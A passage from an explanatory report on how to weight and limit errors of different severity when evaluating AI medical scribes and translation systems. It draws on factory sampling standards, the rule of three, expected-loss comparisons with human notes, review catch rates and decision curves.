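An evaluator who has counted the errors of each grade can test the effect of the weights without collecting more data, by recalculating the score with several sets of weights and seeing whether the decision changes. A minor error should have a weight of 1 in every set, so that the acceptance threshold always equals the same number of minor errors.

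Suppose two AI scribes each write 100 notes. Scribe X makes 60 minor errors, 6 major ones and 2 critical ones, and scribe Y makes 30, 14 and 1. The hospital's threshold is 130 points for the 100 notes. All of these numbers are invented, but most of the weights come from the schemes above:

| Weights (minor / major / critical) | Scribe X | Scribe Y | Better scribe | Accepted at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
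| Equal: 1 / 1 / 1 | 68 | 45 | Y | Both |
| NER: 1 / 2 / 4 | 80 | 62 | Y | Both |
| MQM: 1 / 5 / 25 | 140 | 125 | Y | Y only |
| European Parliament: 1 / 3 / 30 | 138 | 102 | Y | Y only |
| NOHARM: 1 / 8 / 24 | 156 | 166 | X | Neither |

The ranking changes only in the last row, but the hospital could accept both scribes, one or neither, depending on the weights. It would need a good reason for its weights before relying on any of these verdicts.

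X made only one more critical error than Y, which could easily be chance, so the evaluator should also resample the notes, as the translation researchers did, and repeat the calculation. If the ranking changes from sample to sample under the same weights, the hospital needs more notes before it debates the weights.

The average penalties in *Experts, Errors, and Context* can also be used to calculate the major-error weight at which two translation systems change places. For Chinese to English, the second-ranked human translation stays ahead of the best machine translation unless a major error counts for less than about a tenth of a minor one, so no plausible weight would reverse their order. For English to German, two machine systems, eTranslation and Tencent Translation, change places when a major error has a weight of roughly 10, so their order depends on the weight chosen, although rounding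 in the published figures makes that value imprecise.

For the two scribes, Y has 30 fewer minor errors, 8 more major errors and one fewer critical error. Y is therefore better if

8 × major weight < 30 + critical weight

With a critical weight of 25, the ranking of the two scribes reverses at a major weight of about 6.9. The hospital can choose between them without settling on an exact weight. It can show its clinicians examples from the notes and ask them whether eight more major errors are worse than 30 more minor errors and one more critical error.

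## One total score or separate limits for severe errors

A total score lets clean text offset a severe error elsewhere, and better weights change only how much clean text that takes. Some evaluators accept this, while others set a separate limit for the most severe errors.

### What a total score permits

Live captions could contain 20 serious errors per 1,000 words and still meet the NER model's 98% pass mark, provided they had no other errors. At an assumed 150 words a minute, viewers would read three false statements a minute, or 90 in half an hour. One of Romero-Fresco and Martinez's examples is a caption reading "He never talks dirty" when the speaker had said "He never talks to Rudy".

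Passing captions are probably rarely this bad, since serious errors were uncommon in Lexi's captions. But another system could reach 98% with a much worse mix of errors.

The Davis note score, which starts at 4 and loses 0.2 for each grade of severity, allows a similar exchange:

| Errors in the note | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One grade 5 hallucination | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 3.0 |
| Three grade 2 errors of different kinds | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 | 2.8 |

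The note with the grade 5 error ranks higher. In Taylor and colleagues' examples, a physician gave a 5 to a false statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a 2 to recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

Changing the pass mark doesn't help. A hospital would need a pass mark above 3.2 to reject every note whose only error is grade 4, but it would then also reject a note with two grade 2 errors of different kinds.

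Giving critical errors a heavier weight only partly solves the problem, because longer texts are allowed more points. The technical-help client described earlier tolerates 28 points per 1,000 words. If a critical error counted as 29 points, one would be enough to fail a 1,000-word text, but a 2,000-word text is allowed 56 points and could pass with the same error. To prevent this, the weight would have to rise with the length of the text, which amounts to a severe-error limit.

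Adding errors together makes sense when they all burden the same person in the same way. If one editor has to correct every error, ten short corrections can take as long as one long one. Adding makes less sense when each error harms a different person, because error-free notes for other patients don't help the patient who gets the wrong dose. Small errors still need some limit, because a reader who has to work through 60 misspellings may give up or overlook something important.

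### Ways to limit severe errors

The simplest alternative is automatic failure, which rejects any output with a critical error. An evaluator can also set a separate limit for each severity grade, or keep the total score and add a limit on severe errors. The table applies these rules to four invented 1,000-word translations, using MQM's default multipliers and the technical-help client's limit of 28 points. The separate limits, also invented, are 15 minor, three major and no critical errors.

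| Minor / major / critical errors | Points | Total only | Automatic failure only | Separate limits | Total and no critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 / 1 | 28 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 20 / 0 / 0 | 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 14 / 3 / 0 | 29 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Automatic failure on its own ignores everything except critical errors, so it accepts the text with 40 minor ones. Separate limits reject the text with 20 minor errors, even though it has no major ones, and accept a text that is close to the limit for both grades. The combined rule seems the most sensible for most purposes. It lets fewer major errors make up for more minor ones, and vice versa, which is at least arguable, but it lets nothing make up for a critical error.

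The combined rule also removes the need to choose a weight for critical errors, which is one of the hardest numbers to justify. If any critical error fails the text, it doesn't matter whether its weight is 25 or 100. But the result then depends more on whether an error is classified as major or critical, so a hospital that adopts the rule should probably have a second person check every error near that boundary.

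### Demerits and separate limits in factories

Manufacturers have used both approaches. In the 1920s, the Bell System assigned "demerits" to defects in telephone equipment. In one worked example, defects received 100, 60, 25 or 5 demerits, depending on which of four grades of severity they fell into. The worst grade included defects that could injure someone and the mildest included small flaws in appearance, so 20 such flaws counted as much as one dangerous defect.

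The company estimated a defect's seriousness from the trouble and expense it would cause in service, which is a reasonable basis for adding defects together. It used the total mainly to monitor quality, comparing each month's demerits per unit with those of an earlier period and investigating when the change was large enough. Managers who only want to know when to investigate can tolerate some offsetting between defects.

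In that example, defects of the worst grade accounted for 83% of the demerits, so the total mostly reflected them. But in the Davis scores, errors of grade 4 or 5 accounted for only 31% of the points the notes lost, so a new version of the scribe could make more of these dangerous errors and still improve its average by making fewer mild ones.

Inspectors deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods turned to separate limits. According to BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1996), the British edition of an international guide, adding different kinds of defect together is reasonable only if they are about equally important. Otherwise, inspectors should sort the defects into classes and give each class its own limit. An item with defects in several classes counts towards the most serious class.

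BSI treats critical defects as a special case because no percentage of them can be called tolerable. If testing doesn't destroy the product, inspectors examine every item and reject the whole batch when they find one critical defect. Where possible, the producer also stops production and investigates the cause. Removing only the bad item would suggest to the producer that inspectors will catch everything, but even the best inspector sometimes misses a defect.

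The 1963 edition of the Department of Defense standard gave buyers a similar right to inspect every unit for critical defects and reject the batch as soon as they found one. It also let them set one limit for a group of defects and separate limits for particular defects within it, much like the combined rule in the table. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), still has a separate clause for critical classes.

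### Objections to a limit of zero

One objection is that no system can meet a limit of zero severe errors if enough people use it. Suppose an AI scribe makes a severe error in one note in 10,000. Over the 7,545 notes of the Davis pilot, it would have a 53% chance of making at least one. A hospital that promised never to accept a severe error would eventually have to break that promise or stop using the scribe.

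Another problem is that a hospital can meet the limit by testing very few notes. An AI scribe that makes severe errors in 5.3% of its notes, the rate at Davis, would have about a one in four chance of making none in a test of 25 notes.

Both objections apply to a zero limit that is only a slogan. But in factories, the limit determines what people do when they find a critical defect, and BSI points out that rejecting a batch doesn't necessarily mean scrapping it. A translator can correct the critical error and resubmit the text. A hospital could withdraw one version of a scribe, find the cause of the error and test the corrected version on new consultations.

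This works only if "critical" remains a narrow category. BSI advises that a defect may belong in the major class if it doesn't seem to justify such a drastic response. If every wrong drug name were classed as critical and staff had to halt the system every week, they would soon start ignoring the rule or downgrading errors to avoid it.

A limit of zero severe errors for a system also needs a sample size, because finding none in 10,000 notes is much stronger evidence than finding none in ten.

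A test is still necessary when people check every output. Physicians' review of AI drafts resembles the full inspection that factories use for critical defects, and BSI warns that full inspection can become superficial when money, time or staff are short.

### How many outputs a test needs

If a test finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose a severe error occurs in a fraction p of outputs, independently of the others. The chance of finding none in n outputs is

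(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n notes is about 5% when n × p is about 3. When a sample has no severe errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is therefore about 3 / n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 notes without a severe error.

Drug researchers use the same calculation. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* was designed to follow 1,250 patients who took an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6 instead of 3, so the hospital would need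 about 4,600 clean notes.

The required sample grows quickly as errors become rarer. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean outputs. Factory inspectors faced the same difficulty, and the 1989 edition of the Department of Defense standard described its sampling plans as unsuitable for defect rates measured in parts per million.

A test that allows no severe errors can also reject very good systems. If the hospital allows one or two, it needs more notes to support the same claim, but a good system is more likely to pass:

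| Severe errors allowed | Notes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% | 39% |

A scribe with a tenth of the allowed error rate would fail the zero-error test about a quarter of the time. A scribe with half the allowed rate would usually fail each of the three tests. The hospital should choose the test before seeing any results, because adding notes until the scribe passes would invalidate the 95% figure.

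*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. This matters for AI notes because most physicians in the simulation failed to correct the errors in flawed replies to patients. If reviewers in a test caught only a third of the severe errors, finding none in 3,000 notes would show only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. To support the original claim of a rate below about 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need to find none in 9,000 notes.

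A low overall rate can also hide a higher rate for some patients. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 150 of the 3,000 clean notes were about children, the rate for children could still be as high as 2%.

### The uncertainty in the Davis results

The Davis rate of 5.3% comes from 19 of 356 notes. If the notes were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.4% to 8.2%. Across all 7,545 notes in the pilot, that would be about 260 to 620 drafts with a severe error. A hospital with a limit of 5% couldn't tell from these results whether the scribe met it.

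A larger sample would narrow the range. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study whose researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions. They calculated that 2,000 admissions would give an estimate accurate to within one percentage point.

But the Davis notes weren't fully independent. Each physician assessed a median of 11 notes, all from their own visits. One physician's accent, speciality or strict grading could have affected several results at once. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

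Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of notes per physician and ρ is the correlation between notes from the same physician. With 12 notes each and an invented correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.1. The 356 notes would then contain about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 2.8% to 9.8%. Recruiting more physicians would therefore improve the estimate more than asking the same ones to assess more notes.

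The 19 notes contained 23 severe errors, so some notes had more than one. Counting notes with at least one severe error, as Taylor and colleagues did, avoids treating two errors from one confused conversation as separate evidence.

No confidence interval accounts for how the notes were chosen. If the physicians tended to skip assessments on busy days, when patients were more complicated, the true rate could be higher than any of these figures.

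The results also apply only to the version of the scribe the physicians tested. Under sampling standards, a batch should consist of goods made under essentially the same conditions, and a vendor that changes the scribe's language model changes those conditions. In the system BSI describes, factory inspectors adjust how strictly they inspect as quality changes. They switch to a stricter plan when two of five successive batches fail, and return to the normal plan after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail under the stricter plan, they stop accepting the product until the producer has fixed the problem. A hospital could treat each month's notes as a batch and adjust its checks in much the same way.

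### Small samples of translated text

Translation evaluators often have only one text to judge, so they can't collect thousands of outputs. Lommel and colleagues recommend choosing the method by sample size. For samples of less than about a page, or 250 words, they think an ordinary quality score is too uncertain unless the sample is the whole text, so they recommend statistical quality control, the family of methods behind the factory standards. They use MQM's linear score for medium samples, typically 500 to 5,000 words, and the logarithmic model for longer ones.

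These methods calculate two risks instead of a quality score. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting good work, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting bad work. Suppose a buyer tolerates 10 minor errors per 1,000 words, which allows two in a 250-word sample. If errors occur independently, the risks are:

| Sample | Errors allowed | Chance of rejecting a text with half the tolerated error rate | Chance of accepting a text with twice the tolerated error rate |
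|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 2 | 13% | 12% |
| 1,000 words | 10 | 1% | 1% |

A sample of 1,000 words is therefore enough to recognise a text that is clearly good or clearly bad, but texts close to the limit need much more. Lommel and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that a stable score requires more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. They also write that statistical uncertainty stops being a serious problem at about 300 words, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier calculation. The larger figure is safer for texts close to the limit.

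The real risks are probably higher than those in the table. Lommel and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a text are not independent or evenly spread. One misunderstood term can cause a series of mistakes, and a translator may find one chapter hard and the next easy. To reduce the uncertainty in its certification exam, the American Translators Association has candidates translate two different one-page passages and has two reviewers assess the work. Lommel and colleagues leave a practical method for very small samples to future research.

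Small samples are even worse at detecting critical errors. If a long manual has one critical error per 10,000 words on average, a 250-word sample has a 2.5% chance of containing one, and a 3,400-word sample has a 29% chance. A buyer who rejects any sample with a critical error would therefore accept most samples of either size, even though the whole manual contains several critical errors.

### Testing dangerous cases deliberately

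A random sample mostly contains routine cases, so testers can learn more about severe errors by concentrating on situations where errors are likely or especially harmful. For an AI scribe, these might include drugs with similar names, dose changes and prescriptions for children.

The error rate in such a test doesn't describe ordinary use. Suppose 2% of a hospital's consultations are high-risk, and it tests the scribe on equal numbers of high-risk and other consultations. These results are invented:

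| Consultations | Share of ordinary use | Notes tested | Notes with a severe error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Other | 98% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

Severe errors appear in 26 of the 1,000 notes, or 2.6%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the hospital has to weight each group by its real share:

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.3%

The unweighted figure is almost nine times too high. The Department of Defense standard avoided this problem by having inspectors, where appropriate, sample each part of a batch in proportion to its size. Targeted testing deliberately samples some parts more heavily than others, so testers have to weight the results afterwards to correct for this.

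Reweighting doesn't make up for a small sample of ordinary consultations. With one severe error in 500 notes, the true rate among these consultations could be as high as 0.95%, which would put the overall rate at about 1%, more than three times the estimate. The hospital still needs a large random sample to measure how often the scribe makes severe errors in consultations nobody thought were risky.

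Targeted tests are much more efficient for the known risks. If the scribe makes no severe errors in 300 high-risk consultations, its severe-error rate in such consultations is probably below 1%. Because these consultations make up 2% of ordinary use, they would then add less than 0.02 percentage points to the overall severe-error rate. A random sample would need about 15,000 consultations to include 300 high-risk ones.

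The calculation works only if the 300 test cases resemble the hospital's real high-risk consultations. Testers who write the most difficult scripts they can, with mumbled doses and interruptions, will find more faults, but they can't reweight the results because nobody knows how common such conversations are. The hospital can still use those scripts as a separate requirement, for example by rejecting any version of the scribe that gets a dose wrong in one of them.

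## What an AI system's errors should be compared with

To decide whether to use an AI scribe, a hospital needs to compare its rate of severe errors with something, such as a fixed limit, the error rate of the people who do the work now, or the outcome of having no service at all. A scribe that makes severe errors in 1% of notes falls short of a perfect record but does better than doctors who make them in 2%.

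### Three kinds of acceptance threshold

The main advantage of a fixed standard, such as the 98% pass mark for live captions, is that it doesn't fall when the existing service is bad. A broadcaster can't excuse poor automatic captions by pointing to its poor human ones. Everyone also knows the requirement in advance.

But a fixed standard doesn't account for what happens when a system fails to meet it. Suppose a hospital allows severe errors in at most 1% of notes. It would reject an AI process that leaves them in 1.5% and keep using notes written by people that have them in 2% (invented figures). The standard can also let quality fall, because a system that barely passes may replace people who were doing much better.

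A hospital can instead require the AI process to be no worse than the current human one. This roughly tests whether the change makes a patient's record less safe, which is what the patient would want to know. Patients already live with human errors, so rejecting a system that makes fewer errors also does harm. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that burnout and overload contribute to clinicians' errors, and that scribes may reduce them.

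Comparing an AI system with the current human process misleads when that process is poor. If exhausted doctors write their notes at midnight, an AI scribe could match their error rate and still make too many errors. The comparison also needs a margin for how much worse the system may be, because no sample can prove that two error rates are equal. If each new version of a scribe may be half a percentage point worse than the last, four updates could raise the severe-error rate from 2% to 4% without any of them failing the test. Comparing every version with the original human process would prevent this.

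The lowest threshold is being better than no service, which makes sense for a village council that can't afford a captioner. If the council insisted on 98% accuracy, deaf residents might get no captions instead of captions that are 95% accurate. The medical-advice benchmark NOHARM also has a "do nothing" comparator.

However, false information can be worse than none, as with the invented "no chest pain". The lack of a service can also be a choice. A broadcaster that dismisses its captioners can't fairly use a lack of captions as the baseline for the AI system that replaces them.

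The most defensible comparison is with what would actually happen if the organisation didn't deploy the system. For most AI scribes, that is a note the clinician writes. A fixed limit on errors is a useful extra condition when the present service is so bad that matching it isn't good enough.

### The expected-loss rule

The comparison has to cover the whole process, including review, because patients are exposed only to the errors that remain afterwards. If a scribe makes r_k errors of grade k per note and review catches a share c_k of them, then r_k × (1 − c_k) remain. Multiplying by the weight w_k gives the expected loss from that grade. The hospital adds up the grades, adds R, the cost of review, and deploys the scribe if

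sum over grades k of w_k × r_k × (1 − c_k) + R < the same sum for the comparator

For human notes, R also includes the time spent writing them. If the alternative is no service, the right-hand side is the loss from not having one.

Suppose severe errors occur in 5% of AI drafts, close to the rate at Davis, and in 2% of human notes, which nobody rechecks. The human rate and the review rates here are invented. Ignoring other errors and costs for now:

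| Process | Severe errors per 10,000 notes | Caught in review | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human notes | 200 | 0 | 200 (2%) |
| AI drafts, review catches 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 (1%) |
| AI drafts, review catches 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 (2.5%) |

The same scribe is safer than the doctors in one hospital and more dangerous in another. The two processes are equally safe when review catches

1 − human rate / AI rate = 1 − 2% / 5% = 60%

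Costs can change the answer again. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Suppose that is how long it takes to catch 80% of severe errors, that a one-minute check catches 50%, and that writing a note by hand takes six minutes. The hospital can express the weight of a severe error as the minutes of clinicians' time it would spend to prevent one:

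| Process | Severe errors left | Minutes of work | Loss if an error is worth 200 minutes | Loss if an error is worth 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, careful review | 1% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| AI draft, quick review | 2.5% | 1 | 6 | 51 |
| Human note | 2% | 6 | 10 | 46 |

Quick review leaves more severe errors than human notes do, but at 200 minutes the rule still favours it because the saved time outweighs the extra harm. This trade may be reasonable if the doctors use the time to see more patients, but the patients with wrong records may not be the ones who benefit. A hospital that doesn't want to make this trade can add a condition that harm must not rise, however much time is saved.

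Having a person correct AI drafts doesn't always save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

### How much clinicians catch in review

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study of older dictation software. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's interpretation and so affect the patient's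 care, including through billing or legal problems.

| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. *For the record* cites the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. The transcriptionists accounted for most of that fall, but an AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the doctor.

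The doctors' share would fall short of the 60% needed in the example above. But they might catch more in a raw draft, because the errors that reached them were ones a professional had already missed. One error remained after both reviews. A doctor had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, and the signed note left out "as needed".

Doctors did worse in the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, where only 25–35% of them adequately fixed each flawed draft.

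The rate at which errors are detected may also depend on the type of error. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that omissions from AI summaries of long patient records will probably go undetected. A link to the source lets a doctor check a statement, but finding a missing fact means reading the whole record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

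*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to their audit of three scribes, cites a test with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is some evidence against a general difference in how easily reviewers catch them. How hard omissions are to catch probably depends on how much source material the reviewer has to search.

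If the catch rates differ, the rule needs a separate rate for each type of error. Omissions made up 60% of the high-severity errors in Draper and colleagues' test of seven scribes. As a hypothetical example, if doctors caught 30% of those omissions and 80% of the other high-severity errors, they would catch 50% overall.

Software is not yet a good substitute for this review. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

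None of this measures which errors doctors catch when they sign AI notes about their own patients. *From authoring to editing*, which discusses how trainee doctors use AI scribes, says that review as a safeguard depends on reviewers being competent to find errors and actually reviewing the notes. It argues that the published evidence addresses neither condition.

A hospital can avoid estimating the catch rate by comparing finished notes. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* compared notes from before and after family doctors adopted an AI scribe. Two outside physicians rated the notes that the doctors had edited and approved, without knowing which period each came from. They judged quality, structure and clarity from the notes alone, so they couldn't tell whether a fluent note had left something out. Reviewers would also need recordings of the visits to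 count the remaining errors.

### Comparisons of AI and human notes

Choosing a human comparator is harder than it looks. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI scribe's notes with physicians' notes for 97 recorded outpatient visits. Most of the researchers worked for Suki, which makes the scribe. For each visit, a specialist who had not been there wrote the human note from the recording and transcript. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing who or what had written them.

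The physicians' notes scored 4.25 out of 5, against 4.20 for the AI notes, and were more accurate and concise. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, and reviewers preferred them in 47% of comparisons, against 39% for the physicians' notes. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

The AI scribe's 31% hallucination rate would look much worse if physicians' notes hadn't also contained hallucinations a fifth of the time. But a yes-or-no question about hallucinations can't show which notes were more dangerous. One physician wrote all the notes in each specialty, so the human results depend on five people. Unlike doctors in normal practice, they could replay the recording but had never met the patient. Fox and colleagues add that when a standard finds hallucinations in that many physicians' notes, the results depend as much on the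 standard as on the scribe.

Two other studies used hospital documents. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physicians' and AI summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared senior physicians' records of 256 poisoning cases in a Chinese hospital with versions by two AI models. Both studies graded potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 means possible permanent harm. The last column applies the break-even formula to the total number of errors, assuming nobody rechecks the human text.

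| Comparison | Quality, AI / human | Errors per document, AI / human | Grade 4 or higher, AI / human | Share of AI errors that review must catch to match the human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco discharge summaries | 3.67 / 3.77 out of 5 | 2.91 / 1.82 | 6 / 5 errors | 37% |
| Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.14 / 23.86 out of 25 | 2.56 / 1.38 | 8 / 2 records | 46% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 23.30 / 23.86 out of 25 | 2.31 / 1.38 | 5 / 2 records | 40% |

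DeepSeek scored higher than the physicians for quality but produced more records that could cause permanent harm (eight versus two). Neither the quality score nor the average harm per error would have shown this difference, because the average was almost the same for all three groups, at 1.32 to 1.38. Reviewers would have to catch 75% of DeepSeek's high-harm records to match the physicians, although counts this small could easily differ by chance. Newer models may also make fewer errors.

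Physicians in the poisoning study also made serious mistakes. Some wrote milligrams instead of grams or the reverse, and one record listed blood-pressure drugs that the patient had never received.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study of 292 pairs, found the same median quality score for AI and physician summaries, 14 out of 15. However, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 overall, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' ordinary notes, but scored slightly lower for accuracy. That study had only 18 pairs.

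*AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 11 commercial scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know the source of each note, scored the human notes higher for all five visits. These clinicians also worked from recordings, so the result may not apply to notes written in a busy clinic.

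A fair comparison also needs the same reviewers and the same standard for AI and clinician-written notes. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts, and every one had at least one material discrepancy. In their audit of AI scribes, 31.3% of notes had a confirmed error. These figures don't show that the scribes are safer than clinicians, because reviewers in the AI audit had instructions to reject any error they could defensibly reject. A clinician may also leave details out deliberately to keep a note short.

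Checking an AI scribe's notes against a recording of the visit can miss the scribe's effect on what patients say. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey in which a meaningful proportion of patients said they might withhold sensitive information if a device was always listening. If a patient does withhold something, the notes could match the recording perfectly and the doctor could still know less than they would have without the scribe.

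### Net benefit and decision curves

The expected-loss rule requires weights, and people may not agree on them. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, addresses this problem for tests and prediction models that help doctors decide whether to treat or investigate a patient.

The method starts with the lowest risk at which a doctor would act, called the threshold probability, p. At exactly that risk, the expected benefit of acting on a true case equals the expected harm of acting on a false alarm:

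p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm

One false alarm therefore costs p / (1 − p) as much as finding one true case is worth. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing one cancer. The net benefit is:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a test finds 80 of them but also leads to 270 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 80 / 1,000 − 270 / 1,000 × 1 / 9 = 0.05, equivalent to finding 50 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy would have a net benefit of 100 / 1,000 − 900 / 1,000 × 1 / 9 = 0, the same as giving no one a biopsy.

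A decision curve repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds and always includes acting on everyone and acting on no one for comparison. Doctors who disagree about the threshold can see whether their disagreement changes the choice.

The formula applies directly to software that flags notes for a second check. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of having a model list facts and look for them in the note. A single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes. A series of separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 notes have an important omission (an invented rate) and a clinician finds it whenever they recheck the note. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 notes, measured in omissions found:

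| False alarms worth accepting to find one omission | Threshold probability | Separate steps | Single prompt | Recheck every note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 12 | 9 | −350 |
| 5 | 17% | 20 | 26 | −80 |
| 20 | 5% | 23 | 34 | 55 |

The best choice is different in each row. A hospital that considers one omission as bad as 20 false alarms would do better to recheck every note than to use either detector to decide which ones to recheck. The detectors' error rates come from specially constructed notes and would differ in practice.

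Net benefit is harder to apply to the text itself. A note can contain several errors of different severity, so one exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms isn't enough. A scribe also doesn't supply a probability that its note is dangerous. Evaluators can still state the exchange rates they use, try a range of values and include the default alternatives. The earlier table with errors worth 200 and 2,000 minutes does this on a small scale.

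By contrast, *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, describes a "safety score" for US Army systems that uses a single set of costs. An expert estimates the cost of each correct and incorrect outcome, and these costs weight the accuracy calculation. This is simpler, but a single score can't show whether different costs would reverse the decision.

### Who bears the remaining errors

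Two processes can have the same expected loss and harm different people. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a speech impairment, and human notes contain severe errors at the same rate for everyone. After review, the AI process leaves more of them in the notes of patients with a speech impairment (invented figures):

| Patients | Share of patients | Human notes | AI notes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
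| Speech impairment | 2% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Others | 98% | 2% | 1.9% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The average risk has not changed, but the risk for patients with a speech impairment has more than tripled. Most other patients' risk has fallen so little that they would hardly notice.

Draper and colleagues looked for such differences in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a 2026 study in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*. They tested a scribe on simulated consultations, varying the actors' communication styles and repeating the same scripts in seven accents, one of them a synthetic reference voice. Neither the patient's personality nor either speaker's accent made a statistically significant difference to the number of errors. Omissions were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent. The study used only five scenarios to test accents, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

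Speech impairments had a much clearer effect. The researchers tested the scribe on public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment. It recognised almost every word from speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder, but significantly fewer from those with a phonological impairment, which affects the pattern of sounds in speech. This part of the study measured word recognition rather than errors in notes, so it doesn't show how many of the missed words would have mattered clinically. Draper and colleagues recommend that hospitals routinely report results for different accents and impairments.

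Recording conditions and the kind of visit matter too. According to NEJM Clinician, the comparison of 11 scribes used two visits with accented speakers, one with a noisy background and one in which both people were masked. The Hospitalist reported that the scribes performed worst with noise and masks. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the British family doctors who used these tools said that visits with several patients or carers in the room produced more errors, and 35% said the same of patients with complex histories.

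A hospital can apply the expected-loss rule to each group of patients separately. In the invented example, it could use the scribe for most patients and have staff write the notes for those whose speech the scribe handles badly. That would protect those patients without denying everyone else the improvement, as long as staff can identify them before the visit and have time to write their notes.

Each patient group also needs its own human baseline, because human notes may be worse for the same patients. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes appeared in the notes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient's words appeared more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's. But a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would hear the same wrong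 interpretation and might write it down too. To find out how much of the harm comes from the scribe, researchers would need doctors to write notes on the same visits.

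## How AI evaluation weights errors by harm

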